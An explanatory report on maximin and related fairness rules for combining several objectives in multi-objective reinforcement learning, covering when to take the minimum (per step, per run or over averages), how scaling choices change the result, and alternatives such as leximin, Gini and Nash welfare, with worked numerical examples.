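# Maximin aggregation of several objectives in reinforcement learning, and when the best policy depends on past rewards

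## Several objectives, one agent, and the rule of the minimum

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent takes actions that change its surroundings and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. But a single number is often a poor description of what people want. A journey should be quick, cheap and comfortable, and a dam should hold back enough water for farmers without flooding the houses around the lake. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate number for each aim, and someone must then decide how to combine them.

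The most common way to combine several objectives is a weighted sum. Under the maximin rule, a policy's score is instead its value on the objective it serves worst, and the best policy is the one with the highest score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can act optimally without keeping a record of the rewards it has already received, but under maximin such a record sometimes helps. Whether it does depends mostly on whether the designer takes the minimum before or after averaging over runs, and on whether the agent may randomise.

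### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. For a traffic signal, the state might be the lengths of the queues, and the action might be which road gets the green light.

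One run through the process produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Their discounted total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps usually have no discount. The transitions are random, and sometimes the agent's choices are too, so two runs of the same agent can have different returns. The ordinary goal is therefore to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

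A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Policies differ in the information they use. A memoryless policy, often called "stationary" in the literature, uses only the current state. A schedule also uses the time step. For example, a traffic signal might serve the north road on even steps and the east road on odd ones. A history-dependent policy can also use earlier states, actions or rewards. For example, the signal might switch to the east road once the north road has collected a certain total reward.

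A policy can also be deterministic or randomised. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a randomised policy can choose the action at random. For example, a traffic signal that gives the north road a green light with probability 0.6 whenever both queues are full follows a policy that is both memoryless and randomised. Randomising is not always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention that it may be inappropriate for policies that determine a patient's treatment.

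With a single reward, these distinctions don't affect how well an agent can do. By a standard theorem, for which Roijers and colleagues refer to work by Howard from 1960, every infinite-horizon problem with one discounted, additive reward has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and memoryless. Changing the policy over time, randomizing or remembering the past can't improve on it.

It is worth seeing why, since each part of the explanation can fail once there are several objectives. The rewards already received are a fixed amount, and adding a fixed amount to every option does not change which option is best. Two histories that lead to the same state face the same future, by the Markov assumption. The clock is irrelevant too, because the problem that the agent faces at step 100 is the one it would have faced at step 0 from the same state, scaled down by γ¹⁰⁰. And the expected value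 of a lottery over actions is an average of the values of those actions, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The Bellman optimality equation puts all of this into one line. Writing V*(s) for the highest expected return obtainable from state s,

V*(s) = the maximum over actions of [expected reward now + γ × expected V* of the next state].

An agent that knows V* only needs to pick a maximising action in each state. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action also depends on how many steps remain, since an action whose reward comes later is pointless on the last step. The agent then needs a deterministic schedule, which gives an action for each state and time step, instead of a memoryless policy.

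### Reward vectors and weighted sums

In the multi-objective version of the model, only the reward changes. At each step the agent receives a vector reward, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective, and the return becomes a list of totals. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines the return as a random vector, which varies from run to run, and the value of a policy as the expectation of that vector. The distinction between return and value matters little when the objectives are added up, but it becomes important when a designer uses a minimum, which can be applied to either.

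Unlike single numbers, lists of numbers cannot always be ranked from worst to best. If one policy's expected return is at least as high as another's on every objective and strictly higher on at least one, it Pareto-dominates the other and is preferable. Often, though, each policy is better on a different objective. Choosing between them then requires a scalarisation function, also called a utility function, which turns each policy's list of expected returns into one number.

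A weighted sum is the simplest such rule. The designer gives each objective a positive weight, multiplies and adds. Because multiplying and adding can happen in any order, weighting the expected returns gives the same answer as weighting every reward on arrival:

w · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[w·r₀ + γ(w·r₁) + γ²(w·r₂) + …]

The right-hand side is an ordinary single-reward problem, so standard algorithms can solve it and, by the theorem, a deterministic memoryless policy is enough. This convenience is a large part of the appeal of weighted sums. In some tasks, a weighted sum is also the correct objective. For example, if a mine yields several minerals and the owner sells them all at market prices, the prices are the weights.

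The three-action problem, which Roijers and colleagues adapted from a 1982 paper by White, shows what weighted sums leave out. It has one state and three actions. Action a1 yields the reward (3, 0), a2 yields (0, 3), and a3 yields (1, 1). Every action leads back to the same state, so the agent faces the same choice forever. The table gives the results of always taking the same action, with γ = 0.9.

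| Policy | Return | Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a1 | (30, 0) | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| always a2 | (0, 30) | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| always a3 | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For any positive weights, the third action never has the highest weighted sum. Let w be the larger of the two weights. The better of a1 and a2 then scores 3w at each step, while a3 scores the sum of the two weights, which is at most 2w. So tuning the weights cannot help a designer who prefers the even split. With unequal weights, the best policy takes a1 forever or a2 forever, and one objective gets no reward.

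Weighting the objectives equally does not solve the problem either. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which always taking a1 and always taking a2 are both optimal under equal weights, but each gives one objective a return of zero. Tossing a fair coin between a1 and a2 at every step has an expected return of (15, 15), and its weighted sum is also 15. Because all three policies tie, a standard algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will return one of the two lopsided ones.

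The point (10, 10) lies below the straight line from (30, 0) to (0, 30), and maximising a weighted sum finds only points on the outer edge. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner with a similar choice between two sites that each have one of two minerals and a poorer third site that has both. An owner who prefers the third site, perhaps because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, has preferences that no weighted sum of the two minerals can express. In larger problems the designer does not know the shape of the achievable region beforehand, and Park and colleagues point out that weights that seemed sensible may then leave one objective very low.

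### Maximin and its origins

Given two lists of numbers, maximin selects the one whose smallest entry is larger. In the table it selects a3, which has a minimum of 10, while the other two actions each have a minimum of 0. But a3 may not be the maximin answer to the three-action problem, because the table contains only constant policies. The coin-tossing policy has a minimum of 15 if the designer averages over runs before taking the minimum. The next section discusses whether that is the right order.

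The rule ranks (1, 1) and (1, 3) equally, although the second is better for one objective and worse for none. Leximin fixes this by breaking ties on the second-lowest value, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The weighted sum and the minimum are both older than reinforcement learning. Welfare economists rank distributions of well-being using social welfare functions. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare, and the egalitarian function takes the minimum; Park and colleagues call the minimum over objectives an "egalitarian welfare function". The best-known related principle in philosophy is the difference principle in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), under which social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society and measured advantage by goods such as income,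 so it does not follow that a controller choosing an action every few seconds should obey it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi lends some support to the weighted sum.

Reinforcement learning researchers began comparing reward vectors in the late 1990s. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) studied agents that rank vectors by a fixed ordering. In their example, a hungry donkey stands between two plates of food, and if it walks to one, a thief may empty the other. They compare policies first by the food eaten, up to what the donkey needs to stay alive, and break ties by the number of plates stolen. For orderings of this kind, they found conditions under which one memoryless policy is at least as good as every other memoryless policy, which leaves open whether a policy with memory could do better.

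The work of Gábor and colleagues is a precursor to maximin over objectives but not an instance of it, because they require an ordering in which two different vectors never tie. Under maximin, (1, 1) and (1, 3) tie because both have a minimum of 1. Gábor and colleagues use the phrase "maximin criterion" for a different rule, due to Heger, which guards against the worst outcome that chance could bring. An agent with a single objective can follow Heger's rule, whereas the maximin of this report needs at least two objectives.

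*The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2001) comes closer to maximin. It presents an algorithm that moves the long-run average of the reward vector into a target set, even when part of the environment behaves arbitrarily. If the target set contains the vectors in which every objective meets the same minimum level, raising that level as far as possible amounts to maximin on long-run averages.

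### A traffic signal, and whose objectives they are

Traffic control is a natural use for the rule. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on adaptive signals, lists fairness among competing traffic streams as one aim of signal control, alongside high throughput, short delays, smooth signal changes and quick passage for emergency vehicles. According to *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most multi-objective methods in this field still combine the aims in a weighted sum, whose weights often need extensive tuning to reach a satisfactory balance.

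Park and colleagues tested maximin on a simulated intersection of four roads. The vector reward had one entry for each road, proportional to the negative of the total waiting time of the cars on it. More cars arrived from the north and south than from the east and west. An agent trained on the average of the four rewards had an expected return of −2397 on its worst-served road, while the maximin agent reached −1455 (nearer to zero is better). The maximin agent's returns also varied much less across the four roads, with a standard deviation of 175, compared with 937 for the averaging agent.

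The two agents used somewhat different learning algorithms, so the comparison alone does not prove that the rule caused the difference. But Park and colleagues also ran their own algorithm with the four weights held equal, and the gap between the busy and the quiet roads widened again. This is fairly good evidence for the rule's effect, though it comes from one simulated intersection.

The entries in this experiment stand for roads used by different people, but entries can also stand for one person's goals. The mathematics is the same in both cases. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of each. A traveller who weighs time, cost, comfort and reliability is one person with several goals. A reservoir serves farmers downstream, who need water stored over winter and spring for the irrigation season, and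 people on the shore, who want the lake's level to stay within a certain range.

The argument for the minimum seems stronger when the objectives belong to different people than when they belong to one person. A traveller who gives up some comfort keeps the money saved, but a farmer whose crop fails gets nothing from other people's pleasant summer on the lake. Rawls objected to adding up welfare for roughly this reason, that it treats separate people as if they were one. Maximin over a single person's goals needs some other justification, which sometimes exists. Park and colleagues mention computing jobs made up of many tasks, where the next stage cannot start until the slowest task in the previous stage has finished. The slowest task's delay then determines when the next stage can start, which is a reason to use maximin that doesn't depend on fairness.

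## Choosing when to take the minimum

In the three-action problem, a coin toss between a1 and a2 gives both objectives the same expected return, although one may get a higher return than the other in a single run. The designer can take the minimum at each step, at the end of each run, or after averaging over all runs, and this choice determines whether the difference within a run matters.

### Three formulas

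Here rₜ(i) is the reward on objective i at step t, G(i) is the return on objective i over a run, and E is the average over runs. Every minimum in the table is over the objectives.

| Criterion | Score of a policy | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) | E[min r₀(i) + γ min r₁(i) + γ² min r₂(i) + …] | Take the minimum at every step, then add up the results |
| Expected scalarised returns (ESR) | E[min G(i)] | Take the minimum within each run, then average over runs |
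| Scalarised expected returns (SER) | min E[G(i)] | Average the returns over runs, then take the minimum |

According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is the most common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning, while game theorists mostly use ESR. *It's a matter of timescale* describes RSR as the default in single-objective work, where the designer combines the objectives at each step into one number before the agent sees them. So a designer who writes a minimum into the reward function has chosen RSR, perhaps unintentionally.

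The order matters for the minimum but not for a weighted sum, which would make all three scores equal. For example, the rewards (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have a minimum of 0, but their sum, (3, 3), has a minimum of 3.

The scores do always come in the same order. Take any run and any objective j. The lowest return in that run is at most G(j), and averaging both sides over runs gives E[min G(i)] ≤ E[G(j)]. This holds for every objective j, including the one with the lowest expected return, so

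E[min G(i)] ≤ min E[G(i)].

The same reasoning applies within a single run. The discounted sum of the step-by-step minimums cannot exceed the return on any one objective, so it cannot exceed the lowest return. So RSR ≤ ESR ≤ SER for every policy. A policy with a high RSR score therefore scores at least as high on the other two criteria, but a policy with a high SER score may still do badly on some objective in any single run.

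ESR and SER give a policy the same value only if the same objective is lowest, or tied for lowest, in every run. This always holds when the environment and the policy are both deterministic, because every run is then identical.

### The three-action problem over two steps

Suppose the three-action problem stops after two steps and has no discount. The rewards are still (3, 0) for a1, (0, 3) for a2 and (1, 1) for a3.

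| Policy | Returns | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3 twice | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a1, then a2 | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A fair coin between a1 and a2 at each step | (3, 3) half the time, (6, 0) or (0, 6) otherwise | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One toss at the start, then the same action twice | (6, 0) or (0, 6) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under RSR, the best policy takes a3 twice. No action has a minimum above 1, so no policy can score more than 2. Under ESR, the best policy takes a1 and a2 once each, in either order, and gets 3 in every run. No policy can do better, because the two rewards add up to at most 3 at each step, so the two returns add up to at most 6 and the lower one is at most 3.

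SER has the same upper limit of 3, but more policies reach it. Choosing each action with a fair coin toss gives expected returns of (3, 3), so the SER score is 3. The ESR score is only 1.5, because in half of the runs the coin lands the same way twice and one objective gets nothing. Tossing the coin once and repeating the action also has an SER score of 3, even though one objective gets nothing in every run.

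*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The experiment used logarithms instead of a minimum. Logarithms also reward gains to the worse-served group more, but less strictly. Over 100 runs, the policy trained for ESR consistently served both groups. The policy trained for SER served only group 1 in some runs and only group 2 in the others, so service was balanced only on average. In a separate maze task with three objectives, the SER policy had higher expected returns than the ESR policy, but its returns varied much more from run to run.

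### Which order suits which problem

According to *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), ESR is right when people care about the outcome of each run, and SER is right when they care about the average over many runs. The standard example for ESR is medical treatment, because a patient who goes through a treatment once does not benefit from a good average over many repetitions.

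For a daily commute, the choice between SER and ESR depends on how the employer treats lateness. Hayes and colleagues imagine an employee with flexible hours, who can arrive late on some days if other days make up for it, so SER is suitable. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed by itself, and ESR is the better choice.

The rule leaves open how many runs count as many. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study an objective that covers the cases between the two criteria. They run the policy n times, average the results, apply the scoring function to the average, and then take the expectation. With a minimum as the scoring function, n = 1 gives ESR, and the score approaches SER as n grows.

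For the policy that tosses a fair coin at each of the two steps, the n-run score has an exact formula:

3 × (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of 2n. The score is 1.5 for one run, 2.06 for three, 2.47 for ten and 2.83 for a hundred. The shortfall from 3 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so even after ten runs it is more than half a point. Mutti and colleagues prove a general bound with the same 1/√n rate on what a designer can lose by optimising for infinitely many runs when the policy will have only n. They mention a trading strategy that an investor can deploy only once, and a robot that engineers train in a simulator and then judge on a single real attempt.

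Repetition supports SER only if the same people are present for all the runs. A hospital might treat thousands of patients under one policy, with recovery and freedom from side effects as the two objectives. If half of the patients recover but suffer badly from the drug, while the other half have no side effects but stay ill, the averages look balanced even though no patient had a balanced treatment. SER suits a road junction better, because mostly the same drivers come back every day. Accepting a balance that comes from coin tosses also has a theoretical drawback, since SER with a minimum violates the independence axiom, a standard condition on preferences between lotteries. ESR has a practical drawback. Vamplew and Foale (2026) show in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that, with a minimum over two objectives, the best action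 can depend on rewards already received.

RSR makes sense when a shortfall at one step does harm that later steps can't repair. *It's a matter of timescale* gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a collision, and many light knocks do not add up to one hard crash. Two villages that share a well might be a closer example for the minimum, since a double ration next week does little to help a village that gets no water today.

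This protection can reduce total reward. In the two-step problem, the RSR policy collects a total of 4 across both objectives, while taking a1 and then a2 collects 6. In *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022) likewise compare fairness in every time slot with fairness in the totals over a long period, for computer networks. They argue that the long-period version sacrifices less total welfare. Their family of fairness measures approaches maximin as its inequality-aversion parameter grows. If a low reward at one step does no lasting harm, RSR gives up total reward for little benefit.

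### Toxic doses over a month

Some problems seem to call for all three criteria. *It's a matter of timescale* describes a company whose workers handle toxic substances. The paper matches RSR to the harm a worker can suffer from one large dose, ESR to harm from the total over a month, and SER to harm from a high average over years.

The numerical version has three workers, three tasks and a 30-day month. Each day the company assigns one worker to each task. The workers' skill levels are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the toxicities of the tasks are 70, 25 and 10. A worker's daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity plus random noise, and never less than zero. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 from the most toxic task, and the least skilled about 56. The vector reward has one entry per worker, the negative of that worker's dose.

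The paper's utility function is a sum of sigmoids and not a minimum. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, here running from 1 for a harmless dose down to 0 for a very harmful one. The utilities are

daily utility = the sum over workers of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(25 − daily dose)))

monthly utility = the sum over workers of 1/(1 + e^(−0.02(400 − monthly dose))).

Each worker thus contributes one half at a daily dose of 25 or a monthly dose of 400. RSR uses the daily formula. ESR applies the monthly formula to each month's doses, and SER applies it to the average monthly doses. A combined objective divides the RSR score by 30 to turn its total into a daily average, then multiplies the result by the other two scores.

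Four learning algorithms, one for each objective, produced different schedules:

- Under RSR, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skills, with the most skilled on the most toxic task.
- Under ESR, they rotated, and every worker's monthly dose ended up near 400.
- Under SER, workers 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below 400, while worker 3, the least skilled, took the excess.
- Under the combined objective, worker 3 did the most toxic task even more often than under SER.

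The paper presents this as evidence that the choice of timescale changes the best policy. But the experiments used only three random seeds, and some of the differences may come from using different algorithms. The formulas are simple enough to check by hand if one ignores the noise.

| Schedule | Monthly doses of workers 1, 2 and 3 | Monthly utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on the task that matches their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 |
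| A rotation that equalises the doses | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 |
| Worker 3 always on the most toxic task, worker 1 on the second, worker 2 on the third | 188, 120, 1680 | 1.98 |

Without noise, each of these schedules has the same monthly utility under ESR and SER. The ESR algorithm learned a balanced rotation that resembles the second row, which has the lowest utility of the three, so it is probably not the best policy under ESR. The rotation may differ from the SER schedule more because of the algorithms than because of the criteria.

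The combined result has a similar problem. Without noise, leaving everyone on the matching task scores 2.98 × 1.92 × 1.92, or about 10.9, using daily averages for the first factor. Keeping worker 3 on the most toxic task scores 2.00 × 1.98 × 1.98, or about 7.9. The paper also calls the workers safe under RSR and ESR, although worker 1 gets about 525 a month under the matching schedule, above the threshold of 400.

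Sacrificing worker 3 increases the total utility because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high doses, so a further dose to a worker far past the threshold barely lowers the total. If the company replaced the sigmoids with a minimum over the workers' rewards, the worker with the largest dose would alone determine the score. The third schedule would then be the worst in the table, and the equalising rotation would be the best possible.

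No schedule can keep all three workers' monthly doses below 400. Dividing a worker's dose by (1 − skill) gives the toxicity of the task, and the three toxicities add up to 105 every day, or 3150 a month. If no worker's monthly dose exceeds D, the monthly total is at most 4D + 2.5D + 1.25D = 7.75D, so D must be at least 3150/7.75, or about 406. This result supports the paper's remark that the company needs more staff or better protection.

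The timescale still matters with a minimum. If the minimum is taken each day, the best schedule leaves everyone on the matching task, because the largest daily dose is then 17.5, the lowest that any assignment allows. Over a month, that schedule gives worker 1 a dose of 525, and rotating the workers is better. So the paper's main point holds, although its experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Several timescales at once

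*It's a matter of timescale* also claims that researchers have not yet optimised for effects on several timescales at once. This was already too strong when the paper appeared in August 2026. Two months earlier, Kim and colleagues had published a method for objectives of the form

G(E[F(R)]),

where R is the list of returns from one run. The function F turns R into one or more utilities, and the function G combines their averages over runs. (G here is a function and not a return.) If F leaves the returns unchanged, the objective is SER. If G only adds, it is ESR. When both functions are non-linear, single runs and long-run averages both affect the score. In the taxi task, Kim and colleagues moved gradually from one criterion to the other, and the intermediate policies mixed runs that served both groups with runs that served only one.

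Their method does not cover the toxicity problem as it stands, because it requires G to be concave and a sum of sigmoids is not. G is concave if the score of the average of any two inputs is never lower than the average of their scores. The formula also has no separate term for each step's utility, though a designer can add it to the vector reward as an extra entry, much as *It's a matter of timescale* suggests for RSR.

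Maximin fits this framework better, because the minimum is concave. A designer could choose positive weights u, v and w and maximise

u × (SER score) + v × (ESR score) + w × (RSR score).

Here F would list a run's returns, their minimum, and the sum of the minimums at each step. G would take the minimum of the averaged returns and add the weighted averages of the other two quantities. Kim and colleagues assume that F is smooth, so its minimums would need smooth approximations. Their reported experiments use other utilities, and how well an agent would learn this objective is an open question.

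Other work covers further parts of the supposed gap. The toxicity calculation leaves out exposure over about 90 days. *It's a matter of timescale* suggests treating this exposure as the total over three monthly runs. The n-run objective of Mutti and colleagues does this when n = 3, except that it divides the total by three. Outside reinforcement learning, Si Salem and colleagues cite earlier studies of fairness on both short and long timescales by Altman and colleagues and by Lodi and colleagues.

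It is more plausible to claim only that none of these methods handles arbitrary utilities, including sigmoids, at all three levels of the step, the run and the long-run average. The paper tried an evolutionary search, which tests many variations of a policy and moves towards the better ones. The search produced a schedule that was worse, on the noise-free figures, than leaving everyone where they started.

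## Choosing scales for the objectives and how strict the minimum should be

Taking a minimum compares numbers across objectives, so it only makes sense if their scales are comparable. In the toxic-dose problem, the company could measure every worker's exposure in the same unit. But a reservoir operator has to compare water for farmers with a steady lake level for the people on the shore, and these have no common unit.

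### How units and zero points change the choice

Suppose the operator can choose among three policies. The table gives the farmers' water in millions of cubic metres a year and the number of days a year the lake stays within the range the residents want. The last three columns give the minimum when the operator measures the residents' objective in days, in weeks, or in days beyond the first 60.

| Policy | Water | Lake days | Minimum, days | Minimum, weeks | Minimum, days beyond 60 |
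|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 200 | 40 | 28.6 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 160 | 60 | 22.9 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 90 | 12.9 | 30 |

Maximin selects C in the first case, A in the second and B in the third, although the dam, the farmers and the lake are the same in all three.

When the operator counts in weeks, the lake has the lower number under every policy, so the farmers' water never affects the score and maximin picks the policy with the most lake days. The same thing happens if a designer records one objective as a penalty, which is never above zero, and the other as a gain, which is never below zero. The agent keeps the penalty as small as possible and ignores the gain, as if it had a single reward.

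A weighted sum also depends on units but not on zero points, because adding a constant to one objective raises every policy's sum equally. Under maximin, a constant is harmless only if the designer adds the same one to every objective. In reinforcement learning, a designer can easily move a zero point by accident. With γ = 0.9, adding a bonus of 1 to one objective's reward at every step of an endless task raises its return by 10.

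### Ways of setting a common scale

One remedy is to divide each objective by the best value any policy can achieve on it. If the best values in the example are 100 for water and 200 for lake days, the minimums are 0.40 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.45 for C, so maximin selects B. The choice no longer depends on the units, but it still depends on where each scale's zero is. The method also fails for costs recorded as negative values, because dividing one negative number by another gives a larger result for a worse policy. And it assumes that two groups are equally well off when each gets the same fraction of its best possible result, even if one group's best is barely tolerable.

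Subtracting the worst value first removes the zero point as well:

scaled value = (value − worst value)/(best value − worst value).

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) gives this formula, taking the best and worst values over all possible policies. In the example, maximin again chooses B if A, B and C are the only policies. But suppose there is also a policy D, which gives the farmers 40 and never keeps the lake within range. No one would choose D, since A gives the farmers just as much water and the residents 200 good days. Yet adding D lowers the worst value for the lake from 90 to 0. This raises C's scaled value on that objective from 0 to 0.45, and maximin switches from B to C.

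A designer can also measure gains from a reference point, such as what each group gets today. If the farmers now get 30 and the residents 80, B has the largest minimum gain, which is 30. This method treats the present arrangement as a fair starting point, which the worse-served group may dispute. The result also still depends on the choice of units. If the operator counted the residents' gain in months, A would have the largest minimum gain.

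Finally, the designer can put weights inside the minimum and maximise the lowest value of weight × return. Some set of weights makes any policy with positive returns that no other policy dominates a maximin choice, including policies that no weighted sum can select. If each objective's weight is 1 divided by the policy's return on that objective, the policy scores exactly 1, and a higher score would require a policy that is better on every objective. However, the weights now determine the outcome, and maximin provides no way to choose them.

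### Comparing people, or only their rankings

Each of these remedies defines when two people are equally well off. If the objectives belong to one traveller, that person can set the scale by saying how much money an hour is worth. A farmer and a lakeside resident can each do this for their own goals, but neither can say how the other's loss compares with their own.

Watching people's choices does not reveal the right scale either. Alamdari and colleagues point out that doubling all of a person's rewards, or adding a constant to them, leaves that person's best policy unchanged, so an observer who infers rewards from behaviour can't tell these versions apart. They also note that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that people's utilities can be compared, for lack of a universal scale.

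Their alternative uses only each person's ranking of the policies. A problem usually has far too many policies to list, so they describe each one by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted if the problem calls for it. They scale these frequencies to add up to 1. The possible occupancy measures together form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that may have many dimensions. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

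One of their rules, quantile fairness, is maximin applied to these ranks. It uses the largest q for which some policy is at or above the fraction q of everyone's ranking. For a given q, each person's requirement is a minimum expected return, and a linear program can check whether one policy meets them all. Alamdari and colleagues find the largest feasible q by binary search. Among the rules in their experiments, quantile fairness looked especially appealing.

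The three-action problem, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), has only one state, so the polytope is a triangle whose points are the probabilities of the three actions. For each person, tossing a fair coin between a1 and a2 is better than 62.5% of the policies in the triangle, while always taking a3 is better than only a third of them. The coin toss is the quantile-fair policy. If the designer multiplies the first person's rewards by 100, each person's ranking of the policies stays the same, but the maximin policy for the expected returns would take a2 about 99% of the time.

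But the ranks depend on how the designer describes the problem. Suppose the designer adds a second button that does exactly what a1 does. The new polytope contains more policies that favour the first person, so the coin toss falls to the 34th percentile of that person's ranking and rises to the 81st percentile of the other's. Quantile fairness would then shift towards a1, although the agent can achieve nothing new. Ranks also don't reflect how much is at stake, so a farmer whose crop may fail counts the same as a resident who mildly prefers a higher lake. For a public reservoir, openly debating a common scale seems better than using a ranking that hides this difference.

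### When the lowest objective cannot improve

Suppose a fishing village far downstream scores 5 under every policy, and no group scores lower under A, B or C. The minimum is then 5 for all three, so maximin ranks them equally, and an algorithm that maximises the minimum may return any of them.

Alamdari and colleagues leave out people who are indifferent between all policies. This solves the problem when the village's score cannot change at all, but not when one policy would raise it from 5 to 5.01. Plain maximin would choose that policy even if it greatly lowered the farmers' and residents' scores. Scaling each objective from 0 to 1 would make this worse, because the 0.01 difference would become the village's whole range.

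Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) argue more broadly, in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, that maximising only the lowest utility often leads to inefficient results overall. Several less strict rules also give some weight to the other objectives.

### Four alternatives to the plain minimum

Let u be a list of n returns, and write u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎ for the same returns sorted from lowest to highest.

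- **Leximin** compares two sorted lists entry by entry and prefers the one with the higher value at the first place where they differ.
- **The generalised Gini function** is w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where the weights add up to 1 and the lowest return gets the largest weight.
- **Nash welfare** is the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, for positive returns. Maximising the sum of their logarithms gives the same ranking.
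- **Soft maximin** replaces the minimum with a smooth function that penalises low values heavily. A common version is −(e^(−ku₁) + … + e^(−kuₙ)), which approaches maximin as k grows.

The next table scores three lists of returns under each rule. The Gini weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and k = 1.

| Rule | P = (2, 2, 20) | Q = (2, 3, 3) | R = (1, 7, 13) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24 | 8 | 21 | P |
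| Maximin | 2 | 2 | 1 | P or Q |
| Leximin | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | Q |
| Generalised Gini | 4.57 | 2.43 | 4.43 | P |
| Nash welfare | 80 | 18 | 91 | R |
| Soft maximin | −0.271 | −0.235 | −0.369 | Q |

Leximin selects Q because Q's second-lowest value is 3 and P's is 2, regardless of the 17 points lost on the third objective. The Gini function selects P because of those points, but would select Q if each weight were less than one-seventeenth of the one before. Nash welfare selects R because its large proportional gains on the second objective outweigh its lower minimum.

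Nash welfare's choice of policy doesn't depend on the objectives' units, since multiplying one objective by 100 multiplies every policy's score by 100. It does depend on where each objective's zero is set. In the reservoir example it selects B, but if the operator counts only the farmers' water beyond the first 30, it selects C. Soft maximin's choice can change even when every objective is multiplied by the same number, which wouldn't affect the other rules' choices. If every number in P, Q and R is divided by ten, soft maximin selects R, the list with the lowest minimum. The unit therefore partly determines how strict the rule is, and a designer who picks k without looking at the size of the returns may get something close to a plain sum.

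α-fairness is another family of rules that runs from the sum to maximin. *FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, uses it. For positive returns u, the rule adds up u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the objectives, or log u when α = 1. It gives the plain sum at α = 0 and Nash welfare at α = 1, and it approaches maximin as α grows. Raising α can switch the choice away from an option and then back to it. Of the three lists above, the rule chooses P at α = 0, R at α = 1, P again at α = 2 and Q at α = 3.

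### Gini and Lorenz methods in 2025 and 2026

The generalised Gini function is now common in work on fair reinforcement learning. Siddique and colleagues give three reasons for using it: raising anyone's return raises the score, swapping two people's returns leaves it unchanged, and moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises it, provided the transfer does not reverse their order. They require the weights to be positive and strictly decreasing. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows equal and zero weights, so its version includes the plain average (equal weights) and maximin (weights 1, 0, 0).

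Choosing the weights is still a value judgement. Lorenz dominance postpones that judgement by keeping every policy that some decreasing set of weights might favour. It compares running totals of the sorted returns, and one list dominates another if none of its totals is lower and at least one is higher. The totals are (2, 4, 24) for P, (2, 5, 8) for Q and (1, 8, 21) for R. None of the three dominates another, so a Lorenz method keeps them all and leaves the choice to a person. Siddique and colleagues describe one such method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (Michailidis and others, 2024), which trains a network to aim for a requested list of returns. They argue that relying on specific targets limits how well the method adapts to new preferences.

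Their own method trains one network that takes the preference weights as an input, so a user can pick a policy after training. They report fairer results than earlier methods in three test domains. They also state that, for the Gini function and similar rules, fair policies are always among those that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives. This is true if the agent may randomise, because the achievable expected returns then form a convex set, but it is false for deterministic memoryless policies. In the three-action problem with γ = 0.9 and Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, always taking a3 scores 10 and always taking a1 or a2 scores 6, yet no weighted sum selects a3.

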